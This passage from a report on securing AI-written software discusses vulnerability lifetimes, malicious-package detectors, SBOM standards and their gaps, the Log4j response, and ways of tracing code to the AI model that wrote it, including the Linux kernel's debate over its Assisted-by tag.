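*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans across package registries, from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. The average has risen in recent years in most of them.

These figures measure the time until a flaw is fixed, which is longer than the time until it is detected. The difference is usually small for the main version of a program. Przymus and colleagues write that kernel developers typically merge a fix within hours or days of confirming a vulnerability, and the median fix adds four lines to a single file. But their 5.4-year figure includes delays in carrying fixes back to older versions. The median was 3.0 years for the newest long-term version they studied and 7.3 years for the oldest. Severity made almost no difference to how long vulnerabilities lasted, and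 the median was longer for those rated critical than for those rated low.

Qu's much lower figures include ordinary bugs, many of which cause visible failures. Race conditions, faults that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average.

Detection may be getting faster. Qu found that developers fixed 69% of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. The 2010 figure is hard to believe. The data covers only fixes tagged with the change that introduced the bug, about 28% of all fixes, and developers may not have tagged the early ones. Some bugs from 2022 are also still undiscovered, which makes that year look better than it was. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the opposite trend up to 2020: the average lifetime of vulnerabilities grew by about 43 days a year as the code got older. They also found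 that modern fuzzers had no visible effect on the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux, although one fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 fixes. Most of the bugs it found never received a CVE number, so they were not in the data.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a vulnerability's chance of being fixed in the next year hardly depends on how long it has already survived. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is 1 − e^(−365/1501), or about 22%.

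Most AI-written code is too new for a comparable measurement. If its vulnerabilities follow the same curve, 78% of those that eventually get fixed are still present a year after developers introduce them. The true share could be higher, because these studies all leave out flaws that nobody has found. A low count of known vulnerabilities in a year-old AI-written program is therefore weak evidence that the program is secure.

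### Detectors for malicious packages

Malicious packages are easier for scanners to detect, because the harmful code has to do something, such as read passwords and send them to an attacker. But legitimate packages also read files, run commands and contact servers, so a scanner has to determine what the code is for.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. One configuration of Packj, which flags any package that uses sensitive functions, caught 98.7% of the malware, but only about half of its alarms were correct. GENIE flags a package only on much stronger evidence. Almost all its alarms were correct, but it missed more than half of the malware. Datadog's GuardDog, which follows data from sensitive sources to the network, caught 89.9% of the malware,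 and 97% of its alarms were correct.

The best single tool was IntelGuard, which caught 93.8% of the malware, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. It gives a language model examples of known malware, taken from more than 8,000 threat reports, to compare with the new code. SocketAI, which had the same model judge the code without such examples, caught only 44.4%. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial scanner from Socket may do better.

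Even IntelGuard would raise many false alarms on a real registry, where malware is much rarer than in the test. It wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or about 1.5%. If one upload in 1,000 were malicious, then among 100,000 uploads IntelGuard would catch about 94 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 1,480 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 17 would be real. The actual ratio may be better, because popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than others. But a registry that wants to block uploads automatically would still need people or a second tool to check the alarms.

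Some malware detectors get worse quickly. A decision tree called SAP caught 87% of the malware published in 2021 and 39% of that published in 2023. The attackers' code had become simpler rather than more sophisticated, with about half as many calls to sensitive functions per package, and looked more like ordinary code. About 80% of the malware in the collection made no attempt to evade detection. In 21% of cases, the attack consisted only of a command in the package's installation settings, which tools that examine only program code cannot detect.

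GuardDog recovered after its maintainers updated its rules, and IntelGuard caught more than 91% of the malware in every period from 2021 onwards. But the test included only malware that had already been discovered, which may favour a tool that looks up known cases. None of these detectors is designed to find accidental vulnerabilities.

### How many failures can remain?

Long use removes faults, and there is a simple upper bound on the failure rate from those that remain. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that if a program starts with N faults and its maker fixes each one when it first causes a failure, the expected failure rate after time t in use is at most N/(e·t), where e is about 2.718.

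*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) derives an upper bound on a program's expected failure rate after a time t. If a fault causes failures at an average rate λ, the chance that it causes none during t, and so remains in the program, is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t is therefore λe^(−λt). This is small when λ is large, because the maker has almost certainly found and fixed the fault by then, and small when λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is largest at λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), so N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t).

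For a program that started with ten faults and has run for 1,000 days, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.0037 failures a day. That is at most one failure in about 272 days on average. After 2,000 days, it is one in about 544 days. The formula requires an estimate of how many faults there were at the start, but not of how often each one causes a failure.

Time in use adds up across copies if owners report every failure and each fix reaches all copies at once. A thousand copies that run for 1,000 days accumulate a million days of use. After that, each copy fails on average at most once in about 272,000 days, and the thousand copies together at most once in about 272 days. Wide use therefore makes each copy safer, but the total number of failures stays the same.

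The bound depends on four assumptions:

- People use the program in the same way throughout.
- Each failure comes from only one fault.
- Removing one fault doesn't change how often the others strike.
- Somebody detects every failure, and the maker corrects the fault at once.

Real projects often break the last assumption. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this by changing the bound to N·d/(e·t), where d is the average number of failures a fault causes before the maker fixes it. With d = 50, the program with ten faults could still fail about once every five days after 1,000 days. Fixes can also add faults. The Linux bug that lasted 19 years came from a fix for another problem. If AI agents keep adding features, N grows with each release and the new code starts with no time in use.

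The first assumption fails when someone attacks the program. Suppose a fault is triggered by only one input, which ordinary users would send once in a million days. The fault adds almost nothing to the expected failure rate, and years of smooth operation are unlikely to reveal it, but an attacker who finds the input can send it every second. The 156-byte file that crashes lean-zip is an input of this kind. If the attack steals a file instead of causing a crash, the failure may also go unreported. The bound helps estimate how reliable a program will be for honest users, but it puts no limit on the harm from an attack.

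### Searching old code with newer models

Because vulnerabilities last so long, a tool that is better at finding them has a lot of deployed code to search. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Google's Big Sleep use AI models to look for vulnerabilities in existing software. Users benefit only once somebody has confirmed and fixed what these searches find, so the number of fixes measures success better than the number of reports.

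Qu trained a model called VulnBERT on kernel changes up to 2023 to recognise changes that introduce bugs. On changes from 2024, it caught 92.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. It also gave a 72% risk score to the 2006 change that introduced the 19-year-old bug, but this is weaker evidence because that change could have been in the training data. If the model wrongly flagged old changes at the same 1.2% rate, searching a million harmless ones would produce 12,000 false alarms.

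One reason to keep every released artifact, along with a record of how it was made, is that each stronger model can re-examine the whole collection. Archives also let researchers test new detectors on old attacks. The npm registry deletes malicious packages after discovering them, but Guo and colleagues could run such tests because they recovered 4,547 deleted versions from other servers that had kept copies.

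Missing records are hard to replace. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, chose not to import the project's earlier history when it moved to a new version-control system in April 2005. Many vulnerabilities now trace back to the first entry in the new system, and Przymus and colleagues could not tell from that entry when developers had introduced them. Companies need to keep logs as well as code, because they will have to check whether anyone has already exploited a newly discovered flaw.

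An archive helps defenders most when it holds code and records that only they have, because attackers can search public code with the same models. A flaw found after three years may already have done its harm. Newer tools are also not always better. ProfMal, a detector published in 2025, caught 90% of the malware from 2021 but only 66% of the malware from 2023.

Defenders also need to re-examine earlier repairs. In January 2024 a Linux developer noticed that the kernel did not check whether certain field lengths added up correctly. The developer could not make the kernel crash but added a check anyway. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check, and the kernel needed a second fix.

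## Can a bill of materials show where a flawed component runs?

Once somebody finds a flaw, the people who run the software have to work out which of their programs contain it. Most programs include components from other projects, which in turn include components from others. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, found that popular JavaScript projects on GitHub have 1,143 such components on average, and the developers chose only about a tenth of them directly.

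A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. If a company has an accurate SBOM for every program it runs, it can find a flawed component with one search. But the tools that generate SBOMs often miss components, and there is little evidence that SBOMs have sped up the response to a real emergency. SBOMs also don't record which code an AI model wrote.

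### The fields of an SBOM

The current baseline is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on July 29, 2026, with agencies from 13 other countries. It has 17 fields, up from seven in the 2021 version.

| Field | What it records | In the 2021 version? |
|---|---|---|
| **For each component** | | |
| Name | The name its producer gave it | Yes |
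| Producer | The organisation that created it | Yes, as "supplier" |
| Version | The exact release | Yes |
| Identifiers | Standard codes for looking it up in databases | Yes |
| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which | Yes |
| Hash value and hash algorithm (two fields) | A digital fingerprint of the component's file, and the method that produced it | No |
| License | The terms of use | No |
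| **For the SBOM itself** | | |
| Author | Who made the list | Yes |
| Timestamp | When the author last changed it | Yes |
| Author signature | Proof that nobody has altered it since | No |
| Data format name and version (two fields) | The file format, usually SPDX or CycloneDX | No |
| Generation context | Whether the author made it before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a running program | No |
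| Tool name and version (two fields) | The software that generated the list | No |
| SBOM version | Which edition of the list this is | No |

The 2021 version called only for the components that a program uses directly, while the new one also calls for the components of those components, at every level. If the author leaves a field empty, the SBOM should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. As before, each new release should have its own SBOM.

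### From announcement to answer

Suppose a hospital runs a billing program with three components: web-kit 5.2, pdf-writer 3.1 and text-parser 1.4. The program's developers chose web-kit and pdf-writer, and pdf-writer needs text-parser.

1. A researcher announces that versions 1.0 to 1.5 of text-parser have a flaw. An attacker who sends it a specially written document can read any file on the server. The maintainer releases a fixed version, 1.6.
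2. A public vulnerability database adds an entry with the package's identifier and the affected versions.
3. The hospital's scanning tool compares the new entry with the SBOMs of all the hospital's programs, and finds text-parser 1.4 in the billing program. The dependency field shows that it came with pdf-writer.
4. The company that makes the billing program checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw. It finds that pdf-writer passes only the program's own templates to text-parser, and never a document from outside.
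5. The company publishes a statement that the billing program is not affected, and gives the reason.

The statement in the last step is a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). It gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Because it is machine-readable, the hospital's tool can use it to close the alarm. If outside documents did reach text-parser, the company would choose "affected" and tell customers what to do. VEX can save a lot of unnecessary work, but it relies on the company's analysis, and a mistaken "not affected" would leave the hospital exposed.

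The SBOM also doesn't show which computers run the billing program, so the hospital needs its own record of where it has installed each program.

Missing version numbers make the lookup much less useful. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a vulnerability database for setuptools, a common Python package. The search returned two vulnerabilities when they gave the exact version, 77.0.3, and all six recorded for the package when they gave no version.

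### AI systems and AI-written code

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", to be used alongside an ordinary SBOM. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

- **Metadata:** who made the list, when, and with which tool.
- **System level properties:** the system's parts, how data moves between them, and what the system is for.
- **Models:** the identity, origin and training of each model.
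- **Datasets:** the origin and content of the data used throughout a model's life.
- **Infrastructure:** the software and hardware that the system needs to run.
- **Security properties:** protections such as encryption and input filters, certifications, and links to known vulnerabilities.
- **Key performance indicators:** measures such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time.

The entry for a model includes its producer, version, size, architecture and training methods. It also includes known limitations, any earlier model it was derived from, and a hash of its weights (the numbers set during training). The entry for a dataset covers who created it, how they collected and labelled it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. If someone discovered that an attacker had tampered with a public dataset, a company could search these records for models trained on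 it.

That search would often fail today. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency* that many of the largest commercial model makers treat their training data as a trade secret. They also criticise the G7 list for being voluntary and for including elements, such as "security controls", that are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

A more basic problem for AI-written software is that the G7 list describes systems that contain a model. A hospital chatbot contains one, so its SBOM for AI should identify the model. But if an AI agent writes the hospital's billing program, and the finished program runs without any AI, the model is not one of its components, so the program's ordinary SBOM doesn't mention it.

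Neither standard has a field for code that a model wrote. The closest field in CISA's list is the component's producer, but this identifies one organisation, presumably the company that used the model. "Tool name" refers to the tool that made the SBOM, not the one that wrote the code. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group does ask how a synthetic dataset was made, so a model-generated dataset gets a fuller record than a model-written program. Developers who want to record which model wrote their code must do so separately, in a provenance record.

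An SBOM can still help with some AI-written code. If an agent writes a package and 500 other programs install it, their SBOMs should list it like any other package. If the code is instead copied into those programs, it probably won't appear. CISA advises SBOM authors to list pasted code as a separate component, but they can do so only if they know where it came from. A developer who accepts a model's suggestion may not know that it closely matches code in a public library. An SBOM also isn't detailed enough to show copies within a single project, like those that Sun and colleagues' agents made.

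### What generator tools miss

Most SBOMs come from tools that read a project's files and list the components they find. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six of these tools on 3,287 projects and compared the results in pairs. On average, two tools agreed on 8% of packages for C and C++ projects, 10% for Python and 13% for Java. These averages include tools with very different purposes, and the best pair reached 64% for Java. Agreement was no better when the team repeated the test a year later with newer versions, and a tool's new version agreed with its old one on only about half of the packages.

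Low agreement doesn't show which tool is wrong, so Bhuiyan and colleagues compared each SBOM tool's output with the components that projects really had. They took 200 projects in each of three languages and identified the components using the language's own package files and tools. The table gives the average share of those components that each SBOM tool found.

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
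|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66% | 98% | 80% |
| GitHub | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| Syft | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Trivy | 32% | 55% | 27% |

CISA wants users to be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the vulnerable component is not in their SBOM. Most of these tools are not accurate enough for that. Suppose 100 of a company's Python programs contain a flawed package, and GitHub's tool misses it as often as it misses other packages. A search would miss about 43 of the programs.

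Some of the gaps come from different ideas of what belongs in an SBOM. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects. Syft listed 44% of the packages and Trivy 33%, largely because they leave out packages that developers use only to build and test the program. The third tool, cdxgen, includes these and listed 99%. On Rust projects, all three listed at least 84%. Leaving out build and test packages is reasonable when finding what runs in the finished product, but it is a mistake when finding who installed a malicious package, because the package can steal passwords from a developer's machine without ever reaching the product.

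SBOM tools can also fail outright. Syft and Trivy read lockfiles, which record the exact version of every installed package. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, both tools produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that the program has no dependencies. This could matter for small programs generated quickly with AI, if nobody creates a lockfile for them.

Tools also often miss software installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. About half contained manually installed packages, and well-known SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these. Such errors also affect searches for vulnerabilities. In another study the paper cites, nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies.

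Published SBOMs often lack required fields too. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined met even the 2021 minimum, because none named a supplier. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a study in which 7% of SBOMs had all the required fields. A missing supplier rarely prevents a vulnerability search, but a missing version is a bigger obstacle. Only 30% of the Python SBOMs from GitHub gave a version for every direct dependency.

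Few open-source projects publish an SBOM. For *Wild SBOMs*, Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) searched 94 million public repositories and found about 78,000 different SBOM files. Companies may keep many more privately.

CISA writes that SBOM data has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate. The results from Wang and colleagues and from Bhuiyan and colleagues don't support this, at least for lists that free tools generate from source code. A maker could produce a more accurate SBOM by generating it while building the program, when the exact components are known.

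### The Log4j emergency

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep logs of their activity. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to log specially written text. Many companies didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, often because it had come in with another component. Google found that more than 35,000 Java packages used a vulnerable version, about 8% of those in Maven Central, the main Java registry (Paganini, 2021, *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*).

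SBOMs should solve this kind of problem, but they seem to have played almost no part. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the response and consulted nearly 80 organisations. According to FedScoop, none of them had used a software inventory to find vulnerable copies. Some did have SBOMs. *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make ‘SBOM’ functional* (Friedman, 2022) quotes the board's finding that among groups representing SBOM users, "none reported having leveraged them" for this purpose.

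SBOMs were still new in 2021, and the lack of a standard format held back their adoption, so the result might be better today. The board also found that the organisations that responded best "understood their use of Log4j" (quoted in Lawfare's *The First Cyber Safety Review Board Report is Out*). This indirectly supports using SBOMs, since an accurate one is one way to get that understanding.

CISA states that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to new vulnerabilities. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, makes a similar claim for AI systems. Neither cites a study, and no published study seems to compare response times with and without SBOMs or measure how much harm SBOMs have prevented.

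Vulnerable versions of Log4j are still being downloaded. In early 2022 they made up nearly half of all Log4j downloads, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 13%, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads (Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*). Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells security tools, found that the share ranged from 8% in France to 29% in India.

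Downloads are an imperfect measure because an automated system may download the same file many times and never run it, but figures from running software are similar. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that in late 2024 the company Contrast Security found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of the Java applications it monitored.

Safe versions of Log4j had been available for almost four years by the end of 2025, and any scanner with a correct SBOM would flag the old ones. Some people still downloading the old versions may not know they use Log4j. Others may know but not have updated, which a better SBOM wouldn't change.

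### Lists that nobody reads

A common objection is that an SBOM protects nobody if it is unread or out of date. The Log4j experience supports this, since organisations that had SBOMs didn't use them.

Supporters reply that SBOMs were always meant for tools to read rather than people. A tool should compare every SBOM with the vulnerability databases each day and alert someone only when it finds a match. CISA makes machine-readable data a core requirement because companies use too much software to check by hand. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and needs to feed into scanning tools and security advisories.

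Automatic matching is a good answer to the complaint about unread lists, but it can't correct a bad list. If the SBOM omits a component, the tool won't report that component's flaws. If it omits the version, the tool may raise alarms about flaws that the maker fixed long ago, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. A company can reduce both problems by generating the SBOM during the build and checking it against the results of a second tool that examines the finished program.

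Automation also helps keep lists current, because the system that builds each release can produce a new SBOM at the same time. A team that releases ten times a day with the help of AI agents would then produce ten SBOMs a day. CISA acknowledges that this pace could overwhelm the makers and users of cloud software, and suggests that users fetch the current list from the maker's system when they need it.

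Matching works only for flaws that somebody has entered in a database. Robinson and colleagues found that the entry often comes after the fix, so a company with even a perfect SBOM can learn of a flaw late. Flaws in a program that an AI agent writes for a single company may never be entered. The company can use the SBOM to find known flaws in the public packages the program uses, but not mistakes in the code the agent wrote.

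## Can deployed code be traced to the AI model that wrote it?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can show that a program contains a flawed component, but not which AI model wrote the faulty lines. That information matters if the model makes the same mistake in many unrelated projects. Suppose a model tends to write access checks that let everyone in when the list of approved users is empty, and a developer finds and fixes this flaw in one program. If every project recorded which model wrote which lines, developers of other projects could find the access checks that the same model wrote for them and repair any with the same flaw.

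A provenance record is a statement, sometimes signed, of who or what made an artifact, how, and from what inputs. Several kinds exist for AI-written code, but few projects keep them consistently, and most are easy to remove. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually trace it to an AI tool only if the tool added its name to the project's history and nobody deleted it.

### Do models repeat their mistakes?

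Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, looked for AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub between January 2022 and mid-2025, and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. They identified it from the code itself rather than from provenance records, using a detector they built by combining five existing detectors of AI-written text. The one with the fewest false alarms labels the clearest cases, and a weighted vote of all five decides the rest.

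The detector attributed some types of vulnerability to AI much more often than others. It attributed less than a quarter of all vulnerabilities to AI, but 51% of those in which a program exports spreadsheet files without neutralising formulas hidden in the data, and 43% of those in which a program protects stored passwords with too weak a hash. AI-attributed vulnerabilities were about as severe as those attributed to humans, but a slightly larger share of them were open to attack over a network (87%, compared with 81%).

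The paper's abstract also states that nearly identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects. Such recurrence would be the best reason to trace code by model, but the paper gives no counts of them.

The detector is also too inaccurate to support firm conclusions. Wang, Yu and colleagues collected about 80,000 files, half written by people between 2008 and 2010 and half by 11 AI models, and tested the finished detector on 70% of them. It was right 72% of the time, and its error rates imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. In the GitHub projects, it labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written. Its errors could produce shares that high even if people had written every file. It also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although GitHub Copilot became generally available only in June of that year. The detector may partly be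 picking out routine web code that looks machine-written whoever wrote it. Since it can't tell one model from another, it also can't show that any particular model repeats a mistake.

Laboratory tests give better evidence of repetition, since the models Veracode tested mostly failed on the same types of weakness. But if many models share a weakness, searching all code for the faulty pattern makes more sense than searching one model's output. Knowing which model wrote the code helps more when the weakness is peculiar to that model, or when a scanner can't easily recognise it. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy flaws from the project they are working on, so the model's name can also mislead.

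### From commit messages to signed builds

Most projects store their code in Git, a system that keeps every change as a commit, with an author, a date and a message. The simplest provenance record is a line in that message. Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming itself as a co-author by default. A developer can delete this line or type a false one, so neither its presence nor its absence is proof of who wrote the code. It also applies to the whole commit, even if the model wrote only a small part of the code.

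Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for more detailed records, published by the maker of an AI code editor. Each record lists ranges of lines in a file and gives the origin of each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also identify the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. Tracing a faulty line takes three steps:

1. Use Git to find the commit that last changed the line.
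2. Look up the Agent Trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line, and read off the model.

A record can include a hash of the lines so that a tool can recognise them after someone moves them to another file, but changing a single character changes the hash. The draft doesn't specify where to store the records or how to handle them when developers combine or reorder commits. The model's name is optional, and there is no field for a signature. Cursor also states that the standard does not assess the quality of the AI's work.

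Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, fills some of these gaps. Coding agents report which lines they write, and Git AI saves this information in Git notes, which are attached to commits but stored separately. It updates the notes when developers combine or reorder commits. Anyone who controls the repository can delete the notes without altering the commits, and Git does not download notes by default when someone clones a repository.

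Signed build attestations are much harder to forge. Three projects supply the parts:

- **in-toto** defines a format for signed statements about software. Each statement gives a file's digital fingerprint and a claim about the file, such as how someone built it.
- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain, including the source version and the build service. It also defines levels of assurance. At level 1 the statement merely exists. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps builds separate and keeps the signing key out of their reach.
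- **Sigstore** lets developers sign without looking after a long-term key. It checks the signer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and enters the signature in a public log.

| Record | What it shows | Who can remove it | If someone copies the code | If someone edits the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a commit message | Somebody declared that an AI tool helped | The developer, or a maintainer who accepts the change | Lost, unless the project's history is copied too | Stays in the history, but Git links the edited lines to the later commit |
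| Agent Trace or Git AI | Which lines a tool reported writing, and often the model | Anyone who controls the repository | Usually lost, though a hash can identify an exact copy | The edited lines need a new record |
| Signed build attestation | Which source version and build service produced a file | Anyone who passes the file on, though a public log may keep the entry | Still valid for an exact copy of the built file, but lost for copied source code | No longer matches the file |

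An attestation doesn't normally record who or what wrote the source code, so a full trace needs more than one kind of record. Suppose a hospital finds a flaw in its billing program. The program's fingerprint leads to an attestation, which identifies the source version. Git then finds the commit behind the faulty line, and a line-level record identifies the model. If any of these records is missing, the trace stops there.

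Finding all the code that one model has written is harder than tracing one piece of code to its model. Somebody would need to collect the records from many projects in one place, and Agent Trace does not define such a place. Much of the code is also in private repositories. A mark hidden in the code would not depend on separate records, but it would have to survive editing.

A valid signature shows where a file came from, not that the file is safe. A build service will sign a program whose access check is broken, and attackers have published malicious releases with valid signatures. A developer could use in-toto to sign a statement that a certain model wrote the code, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, not that it was true.

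### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

For a few months in 2026, the Linux kernel asked contributors to name the model they had used. The rule grew out of a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy asked for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message naming the AI tool and model version. Only a person could sign off the change and take responsibility for it.

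On July 1, 2026, the Linux kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the names of AI tools with a generic label, "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from the details. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, he said, most people outside the core group ignored the rule.

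Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons for the rule. If a court ruled against a model in a copyright case, the maintainers could find the commits that the model might have tainted. If a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws, they could find the code it had helped to write. Corbet would not guess whether the rule would prove useful for either purpose. In the first test version of Linux 7.2, 706 commits, about 5% of the total, had the tag.

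Kicinski (2026), who maintains the kernel's networking code, was already removing the tags automatically. Kicinski's more serious argument was that the tag is most needed on code from inexperienced developers who simply trust a model's output, but they tend to leave it out because they are ashamed or want full credit. If so, the tagged commits come mostly from careful developers, and searching them would miss the riskiest code.

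Others doubted that kernel maintainers could enforce any such rule, because a contributor can deny having used AI and nobody can prove otherwise. One developer argued in the same discussion that an unenforceable rule penalises people who disclose their use of AI, so they will stop disclosing it. Another replied that contributors who hide their use of AI lose the maintainers' trust, on which kernel development depends.

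On the other side, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to keep a tag because it shows that a change needs a different kind of review. In a July exchange quoted in Stoakes (2026), Kroah-Hartman said the tag was already useful for many changes. Kroah-Hartman cared much less about the wording and noted that some companies refuse to let the model's name appear. Another participant argued that incomplete data is no reason to have none.

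In May, Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, defended naming the model in a discussion of how to judge the quality of AI-written code reviews (Ts'o, 2026). By July, Ts'o opposed requiring the name, because some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret.

Corbet resubmitted Brauner's change on July 22 and asked for signs of a consensus before applying it. Corbet also asked whether a generic label would persuade maintainers to stop removing the tags. Several developers approved the change. The maintainers appear to have merged it by September, when a copy of the Linux kernel's policy in one developer's repository included the generic label.

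In October the developer Sasha Levin, who had originally pushed for a written policy, proposed removing the requirement for even a generic label. *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, although developers are believed to use AI much more widely. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the decision as made, but according to Linuxiac, the maintainers had not merged the change as of October 16.

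Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report saying that contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. The cover letter would be almost as useful to a reviewer as a tag, but Git doesn't store it with the commit, so anyone tracing a flaw years later would have to find the original email. LPAR objects that if serious defects appear, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-written code caused them.

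When the generic label replaced the model's name, the kernel's tag lost the part that was useful for tracing. This probably made little difference in practice, because so few commits had a tag. If AI helped with 40% of the commits in Linux 7.3, for instance, the tags covered only a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. The experience is a strong argument against relying on contributors to declare their tools, but a weaker one against records that the tools generate automatically. A company can require such records in its own repositories more easily than a volunteer project can. When Debian's developers voted in August to allow AI-assisted contributions, they chose not to require disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

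### Tracing known vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker that works backwards from known vulnerabilities to the AI tools that introduced them. According to its description of the method, Vibe Security Radar does this in four steps:

1. It collects security advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses Git to find the earlier commits that last changed the faulty lines.
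3. It checks those commits for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. A language model reads the fix and judges whether the earlier commit really caused the flaw.

The team reported 74 such vulnerabilities in March 2026. A version of the tracker covering May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026 lists 78, of which 43 are critical or high severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories but could examine only the 24% that came with a fix, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those.

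That is a minimum, because the tracker misses any AI-written code without a signature. It also can't examine private code, and it doesn't always trace a fix back to the right cause. If someone reformatted the faulty lines after the AI wrote them, Git points to the reformatting. If the fix only adds a missing check, there may be no old line to trace.

The team estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 370 to 740 cases rather than 74. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose developers rely heavily on AI to write its code. The project has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confidently trace only about 20 of them to an AI tool. If AI had written the faulty code in all 300, the tracker would have found one case in 15. But OpenClaw may not be typical, and people probably wrote some of the faulty code, so the estimate is an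 informed guess. A search for one model's mistakes that relied on the same signatures would also miss most of them.

The cases the team did trace show how useful a record can be. In one OpenClaw flaw, the code for a chat service let any sender through if the list of approved users was empty. In another, the code compared a sender's display name with the list of approved IDs, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID. The tracker links both flaws to commits with Claude Code's signature. To find out whether Claude Code often makes these mistakes, someone could start by checking other access controls in commits with the same signature.

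### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Of the ten most recent vulnerabilities in that version of the tracker, eight involved Claude Code and two involved Devin. Claude Code signs its commits by default, whereas a tool that completes lines as a developer types usually leaves no trace, because the developer makes the commit. The counts therefore don't show that Claude Code and Devin write worse code than other tools.

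Suppose two tools each introduce 1,000 vulnerabilities. One leaves its name on 80% of its commits and the other on 2%. A perfect search for signatures would find 800 vulnerabilities from the first tool and 20 from the second, so the first would appear to have introduced 40 times as many. Differences in use distort the counts further, since a tool that writes ten times as much code can introduce more flaws even if its code is safer.

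A fairer comparison would divide the number of vulnerable signed commits from each tool by the total number of its signed commits. This corrects for how often each tool signs and how much people use it. It doesn't correct for the kind of work, because a tool that people use mostly for web servers will have more chances to create a serious flaw than one they use for documentation. It also doesn't correct for developers removing signatures more often from careless work, as Kicinski's argument suggests they might.

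Publishing raw counts of flaws by tool also gives companies a reason to stop their tools from signing code. A company could lower its count by turning off the signature without fixing any flaws, and its customers would then find it harder to trace the flaws in their code.

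## Can a watermark identify AI-generated code?

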